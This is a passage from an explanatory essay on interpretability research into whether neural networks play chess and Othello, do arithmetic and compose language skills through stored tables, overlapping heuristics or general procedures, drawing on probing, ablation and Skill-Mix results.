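| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| The player's rook or queen when a check will cost it | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens immediate mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Recall is low for the tactical features partly because the network spreads one idea over several features. The first three rows contain information that heuristics use, while the last two involve a move that has not happened yet. The network seems to build one kind of feature from the other, so sorting them into heuristics and look-ahead would be somewhat arbitrary.

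### Solutions that the network finds and drops

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a position where White can give mate at once with the queen, but the network assigned this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture a higher one. The researchers traced the error to features that exaggerate the importance of defending with another pawn. Such failures are unusual for this network, which finds 99.9% of mates in one, but an older Leela network has made thousands of similar mistakes.

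Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They fed the activations after each layer straight into the network's final step to see what move it would choose if it stopped there. The network's rating rose from 351 with no layers to 1117 after layer 11 and 2268 at the end, so the last three layers added more than all the earlier ones combined.

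On some puzzles, the network found the right move partway through its processing but output a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the tests for look-ahead on them. The results were similar to those for solved puzzles, though patching had somewhat smaller effects. Probes found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the right move first just before the last processing step.

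The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers put more weight on keeping the king safe and reducing the opponent's threats. When they altered the activations to reduce the weight the network gave to those threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. They conclude that the network finds the solution by look-ahead and a learned preference for safe play then overrides it.

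The success of this alteration is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The alteration also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that the network had not solved after any layer, so it does more than recover finished solutions. It makes the network more aggressive, and aggressive moves are usually right in puzzles. The middle layers also favour attacking moves, and that bias, rather than look-ahead, may explain some of the sacrifices they selected. Sandmann and colleagues ran a more direct test on forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move was the first choice just before the final layer. Zeroing the single attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had identified removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, which supports look-ahead in part of the set.

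Leela's networks learn to imitate the choices of a search program, and that program put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move in the forgotten puzzles, so the error doesn't come from the training objective. Such positions are probably rare in the training games, where safe play usually works. The network therefore contains both some look-ahead and a heuristic that can override it, and we can't tell from the final move which of them was right.

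Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a different network, Maia-3, which imitates human players and takes a player's rating as part of its input. Raising that rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the influence on its choices towards later attention layers. For a knight move that attacks the king and queen at once, the average moved by 0.88 layers. The shift showed no clear trend with the length of a mate. Compared with the shift for the best other move, it was 0.15 layers for a mate in one, 0.10 for a mate in two and 0.12 for a mate in three. We might expect a bigger shift for longer mates if each further step of look-ahead needed more layers. However, this is only weak evidence against step-by-step look-ahead, because Litman measured how the influence shifts with the rating, not how many layers each mate takes.

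None of these studies counts all the rules behind a chess network's play, and we would need that count to say whether a compressed table could be enough. Researchers have come closer to a count in simpler tasks.

### A thousand patterns for Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a straight, unbroken line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, receives the list of moves so far, but not the board, and predicts which moves are legal next.

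Earlier probing showed that the board can be read from Othello-GPT's activations. When researchers changed the activations to make the probe output a different board, the network instead predicted moves that were legal on the new board. The network therefore reconstructs the board and uses it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examines how it does this.

The network seems to reconstruct the board by combining many local rules. One rule is that if a player places a disc on a4, and b4 and c4 are not empty, then b4, c4 and d4 probably belong to that player. This rule ignores who owned the discs before, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error.

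To find the legal moves, the network has to recognize the lines that make them legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, each made up of an empty square, then one or more opposing discs in a row, then one of the player's own discs. Many of the network's neurons (its individual units) are active when any of a few patterns for the same move is present. The post reports 610 neurons that do this almost perfectly. Those in three of the layers cover 75.2% of all patterns, or 90.6% under a slightly looser standard. The real coverage is probably higher, because 76 of the patterns are for moves to the four centre squares, which are occupied from the start.

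Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5% on average. Removing one in the final layer raised it by 15%, so some neurons counteract others. The post presents a bag of independent heuristics as its best guess, but its evidence can't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

Othello allows up to 7×10^29 arrangements of discs, counting three states for each outer square and two for each centre square. About a thousand patterns are enough to find the legal moves in all of them. These patterns act as a compressed table that covers more positions than any network could store individually. But the table covers only the rules of the game, because Othello-GPT was trained on random legal moves rather than on games played to win. Playing well could take far more patterns.

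"Heuristics" may also be the wrong word. The rules for reconstructing the board can be wrong, but each of the 1,036 patterns is an exact condition for a legal move, and the full list is the rule of the game written out for every square. In a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a reader points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If a network runs them all at once, the program's loop disappears and only the separate checks remain. The reader suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list, which is possible for the legal-move patterns.

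### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Language models can answer simple sums without writing out any working. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how they do this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, mainly using Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. This model receives each number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token, not as separate digits.

The counting argument cannot rule out a lookup table here. There are 501,501 additions of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000. At ten bits per answer, a complete table takes about 5 million bits, which would fit into 1.4 million parameters at 3.6 bits each. Only examining the model's internals can show whether it uses such a table.

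Nikankin and colleagues patched one component at a time to find the circuit that does the arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, where the later layers build up the answer. When everything outside this circuit was replaced with average activations, the circuit still achieved 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. For each operation, 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, or 3,200 in total, were enough to keep performance high. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operation are not important for the others.

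Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all answers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three patterns. The real neurons are less tidy and many overlap, but each one still narrows the answer a little, and their effects on the scores add up.

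Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the 3,200 neurons to a pattern of this kind. That figure is fairly generous, because they drew up the list of patterns themselves and a neuron qualified if at least 60% of the problems matched. Ablation gives better evidence. Removing all neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that fit it from about 95% to 66% on average, and usually had less effect on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero if the neurons matched the problem. This held at every stage of training they examined, so the heuristics had not replaced some earlier method.

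The mechanism also fails in a way that an exact procedure would not. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less.

So the model uses a compressed table, with about one neuron for every 157 possible additions. But each of these neurons has about 12,000 parameters, which makes some 39 million for addition alone, or 28 times what the verbatim table would need. The comparison is rough because the neurons do other work as well, but lack of space can't have forced the model to use rules. Nikankin and colleagues also note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

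### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced an addition through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found similar rules working along two paths. For 36 + 59, the calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Some features represent the last digits of the two numbers, and others represent their approximate size.
2. On one path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums that end in 5.
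3. On the other path, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activates a feature for sums near 92.
4. The two results together favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The feature in step 2 works like one entry in the table of a hundred digit sums, but here the rough estimate replaces the carry. The last digit leaves 85, 95 and 105 as candidates, and any estimate within 5 of the true sum can identify the right one. This heuristic gives an exact answer, but it becomes harder to use for long numbers because the estimate still has to be within 5.

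The researchers tested this account by suppressing features. Without the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, which has the right size but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the final 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. So the account is probably right in outline but incomplete. The method also relies on an approximation of the network's activations, with an error of about 22% in this case, so it can miss whatever the approximation leaves out. Claude's own explanation doesn't help, because it describes carrying the one instead.

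In a smaller model with the same general pattern, 2,931 features were prominent in the 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. That isn't much compression, but the features are also used outside written-out sums. In Claude, the feature for 6 + 9 helped to produce the year 1995 in a reference to volume 36 of a journal in which each volume's year is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the answer changed to 1998. One stored entry can therefore be used in many kinds of text, and a count of sums doesn't include those other uses.

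Subhash's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a single procedure for addition. On this account, language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines position along a line with positions on several circles. They add two numbers by adding their angles, as one adds hours on a clock face. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The total is 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 15. One rule for adding angles could thus replace a hundred stored sums of two digits.

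The two descriptions are partly compatible. A neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 may be responding to a position on the ten-step circle, and position along the line could supply the rough estimate. But some of Claude's features, such as those for numbers that begin with particular digits, don't fit the circles well. If the angle account is largely right, thousands of neurons are carrying out a procedure that takes a few lines to write down. Counting the neurons that researchers label as heuristics would then greatly overstate how many separate rules the model has learned.

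## Does the argument carry over from board games to language?

Linguistics has its own counting argument, about learning time rather than storage. The psychologist George Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky made it in *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), against the idea that people choose each word by how often it has followed the words before it.

### A billion parameters in a childhood

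The model they criticized uses a table with an entry for every run of k words. Each entry holds the probability of every possible next word, estimated by counting how often each word follows that run in a large body of text. Four words of context are enough to produce strings like "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms". Longer contexts give more sensible text, but the number of entries grows exponentially with k.

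In one of Miller and Chomsky's example sentences, the second word is the plural subject "people" and the seventeenth is its verb, "are". To get the verb right, the table has to take in the 15 words before it. Even a vocabulary of only 1,000 words then allows 1,000^15 = 10^45 contexts. Miller and Chomsky also considered a much smaller table, which stores sequences of grammatical categories instead of words. With about four categories to choose from at each point, it has 4^15 entries, or about 10^9. They still thought a child could not learn that many values in a childhood of 10^8 seconds. (That is only about three years, but even a twelve-year childhood would require more than two entries a second, and each entry takes several examples.)

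The argument works against any table whose entries have to be learned separately, but not against a learner that uses the same parameters for many contexts, because each sentence it learns from helps set parameters it also uses for other sentences. For example, a program could get the verb right by storing one bit, whether the subject is plural, until the verb arrives. This would work for any subject and any number of words in between, without statistics about 15-word runs.

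Language models share their parameters between contexts in this way, and they train on far more text than Miller and Chomsky imagined. The model with 8 billion parameters that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 for each parameter. Yet 15 trillion tokens contain fewer than one in 10^31 of the 10^45 contexts. So Miller and Chomsky were right that nobody could learn the full table, but a system can predict one word after another without it.

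In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) concludes more broadly that these models undermine strong claims that language is innate. The arithmetic gives some reason for caution, because that model saw 150,000 times as many tokens as the words a child would hear in 10^8 seconds at one word per second. The models show that a general learner can pick up grammar from an enormous amount of text, but not that it could do so from what a child hears.

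### What makes language different from chess?

The rules of chess determine which moves are best, even if nobody can work them all out, but no rules determine the right reply to "How was your weekend?", and many replies would be acceptable. This saves a verbatim table only a little space. If one in a million of Block's 10^15 meaningful sentences is an acceptable reply, storing an acceptable one takes about 20 bits, instead of the 50 needed to specify a particular sentence. The table still needs an entry for every possible conversation, so that saving is trivial. A compressed table benefits much more, because a rough rule is far more likely to produce one of a billion acceptable replies than a single best move.

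Some inputs are also much more common than others. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the rth most common word appears with frequency proportional to 1/r. If the frequencies of a million different questions followed the same law, a table of the 1,000 most common, or 0.1% of them, would answer 52% of what people ask. A table of 10,000 would answer 68%, and a table of 100,000 would answer 84%. Each additional 16 percentage points therefore takes a table ten times as large.

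The biggest difference is that a language model needs facts. A short program can in principle generate every best move in chess, but no program can work out when a university was founded without being given that information.

### Facts that have to be stored

Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store, since it could be any of roughly 500 years. If a model reliably answers a million unrelated questions of this kind without looking anything up, it must have stored about 9 million bits. The counting bound therefore has a different use here, which is to show that such a model contains something like a table.

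Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 models on them, with published sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of correct answers. Li's explanation, that larger models store rarer facts, is close to the calculation above. One of Li's filters may exaggerate the trend with size, because it dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right.

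Comparing models over time gives stronger evidence. On ordinary benchmarks, capability per parameter has been doubling about every 3.5 months, a trend known as the Densing Law. Li calculated how fast factual scores should have risen at a given model size if they had followed the same trend. Across 100 models with known release dates, the estimated rise was a tenth of that and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers have evidently learned to fit the same reasoning into fewer parameters, but not the same facts. This makes sense if reasoning depends on general procedures, which better training can make more compact, while each fact needs its own entry.

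Even so, these entries don't make a verbatim table in the strict sense. People can ask for a founding year in hundreds of wordings and many languages, and a model that stored each wording separately would waste most of its space. General rules probably reduce the question to a name and an attribute, which then select a stored value. Li cites earlier research in which some transformer layers act as memories of this kind, and researchers have located and edited individual facts in them.

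Models store some passages word for word as well. To measure this on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues calculated how much a trained model helps compress a training passage beyond what a larger model trained on much more text provides. This excludes text that anyone who knows the language could predict. For example, a model that can work out 2^100 need not have memorized the answer, even if the calculation was in its training data.

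With small training sets, the models stored the text until they ran out of capacity. With larger sets, the amount of specific text they retained fell, and they learned more reusable patterns. Running out of capacity seems to push a network from a verbatim table towards a compressed one. It can't be the only cause, since Llama3-8B adds numbers using overlapping rules even though it has ample room for a table of the answers.

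Morris and colleagues predict that for most current models, nobody could reliably tell whether an average passage was in the training set. But many individual passages could still be exceptions. Aerni and colleagues found that chatbots reproduce long strings from the web, and Li cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that larger models memorize more. So a language model probably contains a large store of facts and a smaller store of exact passages, alongside whatever lets it handle sentences that nobody has written before.

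### More combinations than text

A model can look up part of what it writes, so we need a way to test the rest. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that only mimics its training text. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue against this view of language models by counting combinations of skills, such as using a metaphor or working out what a pronoun refers to.

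With 10,000 skills, there are about 4.2×10^14 sets of four. If we cut 15 trillion tokens into 100-token passages, we get 1.5×10^11 passages. Even if every passage used ten skills, and so contained 210 different sets of four, the whole text would cover less than 8% of the sets. A model trained on this text that can handle 10% of the sets must handle some whose four skills never appeared together in a passage.

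Arora and Goyal also predict how this ability grows. They assume that each piece of text needs a random set of skills, drawn independently, and that a tenfold increase in scale halves the avoidable part of a model's prediction error. A model ten times larger should then be at least as good with pairs of skills as the smaller one was with single skills, and a model a hundred times larger should be at least as good with sets of four. The theory does not describe what happens inside the model, so it leaves open whether the model combines skills by reasoning or by overlapping rules.

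Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the idea into a test. They collected 101 language skills, all described on Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics. The test draws k skills and a topic at random, and the model has to show all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences on that topic. In one example the topic was dueling and the skills were metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and the statistical syllogism (arguing from what is mostly true to a particular case). GPT-4 wrote a duelist's boast that his victory in a "dance with steel" is as certain as an object's fall. The duelist adds that he must be nimble, because most duelists of his reputation are, and that only uneven ground could defeat him. The answer was four sentences long, one over the limit, and GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check. Yu and colleagues needed more than seven minutes on average for a question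 with four skills.

With so few skills, the number of combinations is not enough for the argument. There are about 8 billion ways to choose five of the 101 skills and one of the topics, whereas RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that Yu and colleagues used as a stand-in for GPT-4's undisclosed training text, has up to 50 billion sentences. The argument depends instead on how rare the skills are. Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common ones and had GPT-4 check samples of text for the others. They concluded that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of short passages and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with a given combination is at most

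0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 5×10^10.

The next table compares this number with GPT-4's score on the strictest version of the test, which also takes off points for naming a skill instead of showing it.

| Skills (k) | Expected passages per combination, at most | Full marks for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,000 | 95% |
| 3 | 330 | 66% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

With five skills, a model that could only copy would succeed on at most 7% of combinations, because the others never occur in the text. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least two-fifths of its successes must have been new combinations. With six skills, nearly all of its successes must have been new combinations. None of the other models earned full marks even with four skills.

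GPT-4's score falls most steeply between four skills and five, where the combinations disappear from the training text, as we would expect from copying. But its score hardly drops between five skills and six, even though the combinations become about 70 times rarer. Copying can't explain that, although each score comes from only 100 combinations, with the best of three attempts counted.

### Are skills independent?

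Yu and colleagues tested independence for pairs of skills but not for larger sets, because the work grows quickly with the size of the set. Skills could easily cluster, since a debate or a sermon contains more rhetorical devices than a recipe does. Suppose all the skills occur only in a fraction 1/c of the text and are independent within it. Pairs are then c times as common as independence predicts, and sets of k skills are c^(k−1) times as common. With five skills, copying could account for GPT-4's whole score at c = 1.15. With six, c would have to be about 2.4, and a test of pairs should reveal an excess that large.

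The estimate also depends on passage length and the amount of training text. The frequencies come from three-sentence passages, but the test allows four sentences for five skills and five sentences for six skills. If skills and topics become more frequent in proportion to length, the expected number of passages rises to 0.38 for five skills and 0.035 for six. GPT-4 may also have seen much more text than RedPajama contains. With 15 trillion tokens and no adjustment for length, the expected numbers are 0.85 and 0.012.

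So the result with five skills is weak evidence. The result with six skills holds after any one of these corrections, but not after correcting for both the longer passages and the larger training set. A stronger model could settle the matter by succeeding with more skills, because each additional skill makes a combination about 70 times rarer.

### Could one template per skill be enough?

The dueling answer is mostly a string of clauses, each showing one or two of the skills. A system could produce something similar from 101 templates, each with a gap for the topic, plus a way of joining them. These templates would cover all 8 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, just as a piece-square table with 768 numbers can score any chess position. Success on new combinations therefore rules out a table of whole answers, but not a compressed table.

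The test makes templates harder to use, because the limit of k − 1 sentences forces at least two skills into the same sentence and the answer has to make sense. But Yu and colleagues left out skills that combine badly with others, and the graders were themselves language models, which gave the point for making sense to more than 90% of answers. Human graders were stricter about whether answers made sense. So the requirement to make sense, which is the one most likely to expose a string of templates, was probably the easiest to satisfy.

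Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, provide better evidence. They trained small models on short texts that GPT-4 had written. Some texts showed a single skill, and others combined two or three of 53 literary and rhetorical skills. They then tested the models on combinations of 48 other skills, such as logical and physical reasoning, which had appeared in the training texts only one at a time. The table gives the share of full marks for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat.

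| Training texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| Single skills only | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

The second row shows that a model with a good template for each skill would still need to learn how to combine them. The last row shows that a model can learn this from about 10,000 examples and apply it to skills it has never seen combined, and to larger sets of skills than it trained on. Zhao and colleagues call this ability a "meta-skill". The gains were similar when Claude 3 Opus graded the answers, so they were not just the result of GPT-4 giving higher grades to its own style.

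One general method of joining skills would replace billions of stored combinations. We can't tell from these scores how sophisticated that method is, because a model that had only learned to pack several clauses into a sentence might also do well. Zhao and colleagues point out that all these skills are fairly closely related. Even after further training that included some four-skill texts, their models got only 2% to 5% of full marks on five uncommon skills from the held-out group. That is below the 11% they estimate copying could achieve with 2 trillion tokens of training text.

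A stricter test would use problems in which the skills have to interact. *OMEGA* (2025) does this for mathematics. Each test problem needs two skills that the training set covers separately, and applying them one after the other does not solve it. Skills can fail to combine even in simple settings. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies a model that has learned operations on digit strings separately, and tests whether training each operation alongside other learned ones helps the model combine it with operations it was not paired with in training.

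Later research has used Skill-Mix for other purposes, often in ways that can't show whether a model is parroting its training data. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), for instance, trains a 3-billion-parameter model on two of the ten skills that Yu and colleagues published. Ten skills form only 45 pairs, and a large training set probably contains thousands of examples of each pair.

### Searching in writing

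The discussion so far concerns what a network can do with a fixed amount of computation. A language model produces one token per pass through its layers, and that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. If the model generates its reasoning before its answer, the text stores intermediate results, and a longer text allows more steps that depend on earlier ones.

Suppose a model has to check whether an odd number of features are present. With 1,000 features, an exact list of rules would need 2^1000 entries. A model that goes through the features one at a time and writes "odd" or "even" after each needs only four entries, one for each combination of the last word written and whether the next feature is present. Each step is a lookup in a verbatim table, but the process as a whole is a general procedure.

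Search can work the same way. The model writes down a candidate move, the opponent's best reply and a verdict, then does the same for another candidate and compares the two. Even if every pass used only heuristics, the whole process would be runtime search. In Alan Turing's abstract computers of 1936, a fixed table likewise determines each step and a tape holds the results. With enough tape and time, a table of a few dozen entries can run any program. So if a language model can write out intermediate steps, finding a lookup table inside it wouldn't show that it can't search.

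Letting a model write before it answers does not get around the counting bound. A model with B bits of storage and a fixed rule for choosing each token still realizes at most 2^B functions, however much it writes. But these can now include functions that a small program takes a long time to compute. The short but hopelessly slow program for perfect chess is the extreme case. The theorem on universal plans also need not apply, because it covers only agents that choose each action quickly, and a model that writes first can take longer to choose.

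In chess experiments by Pleiss and colleagues, language models that did little or no reasoning played random positions about as badly as someone choosing legal moves at random, partly because an illegal move counted as a loss. GPT-5 made illegal moves far less often in these positions when it reasoned for longer. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the extra reasoning steps.

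Written reasoning can also help models combine skills, since the result of one skill can become the input of the next. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) reports that models trained to write their reasoning in a form suited to combining skills did 8.8% better on average than models trained on ordinary written reasoning. The test required the models to select and use the right two of three skills they had learned separately.

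*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studies Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Models rewarded for correctly solving puzzles with three and four numbers could also solve some with five and six. In another experiment, the researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with all its four-number extensions, and the model still learned to produce solutions of those forms. It could not have copied them from the training puzzles, though its earlier training probably included such expressions.

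The paper suggests that the main remaining obstacle is a "lookahead bottleneck". Its results with six numbers are consistent with that, since the network solved only about 40% of the puzzles even with 32 attempts at each. Anyone can check a Countdown solution by doing the arithmetic, so making 32 attempts and keeping one that works is a simple search in which the network only has to supply the candidates.
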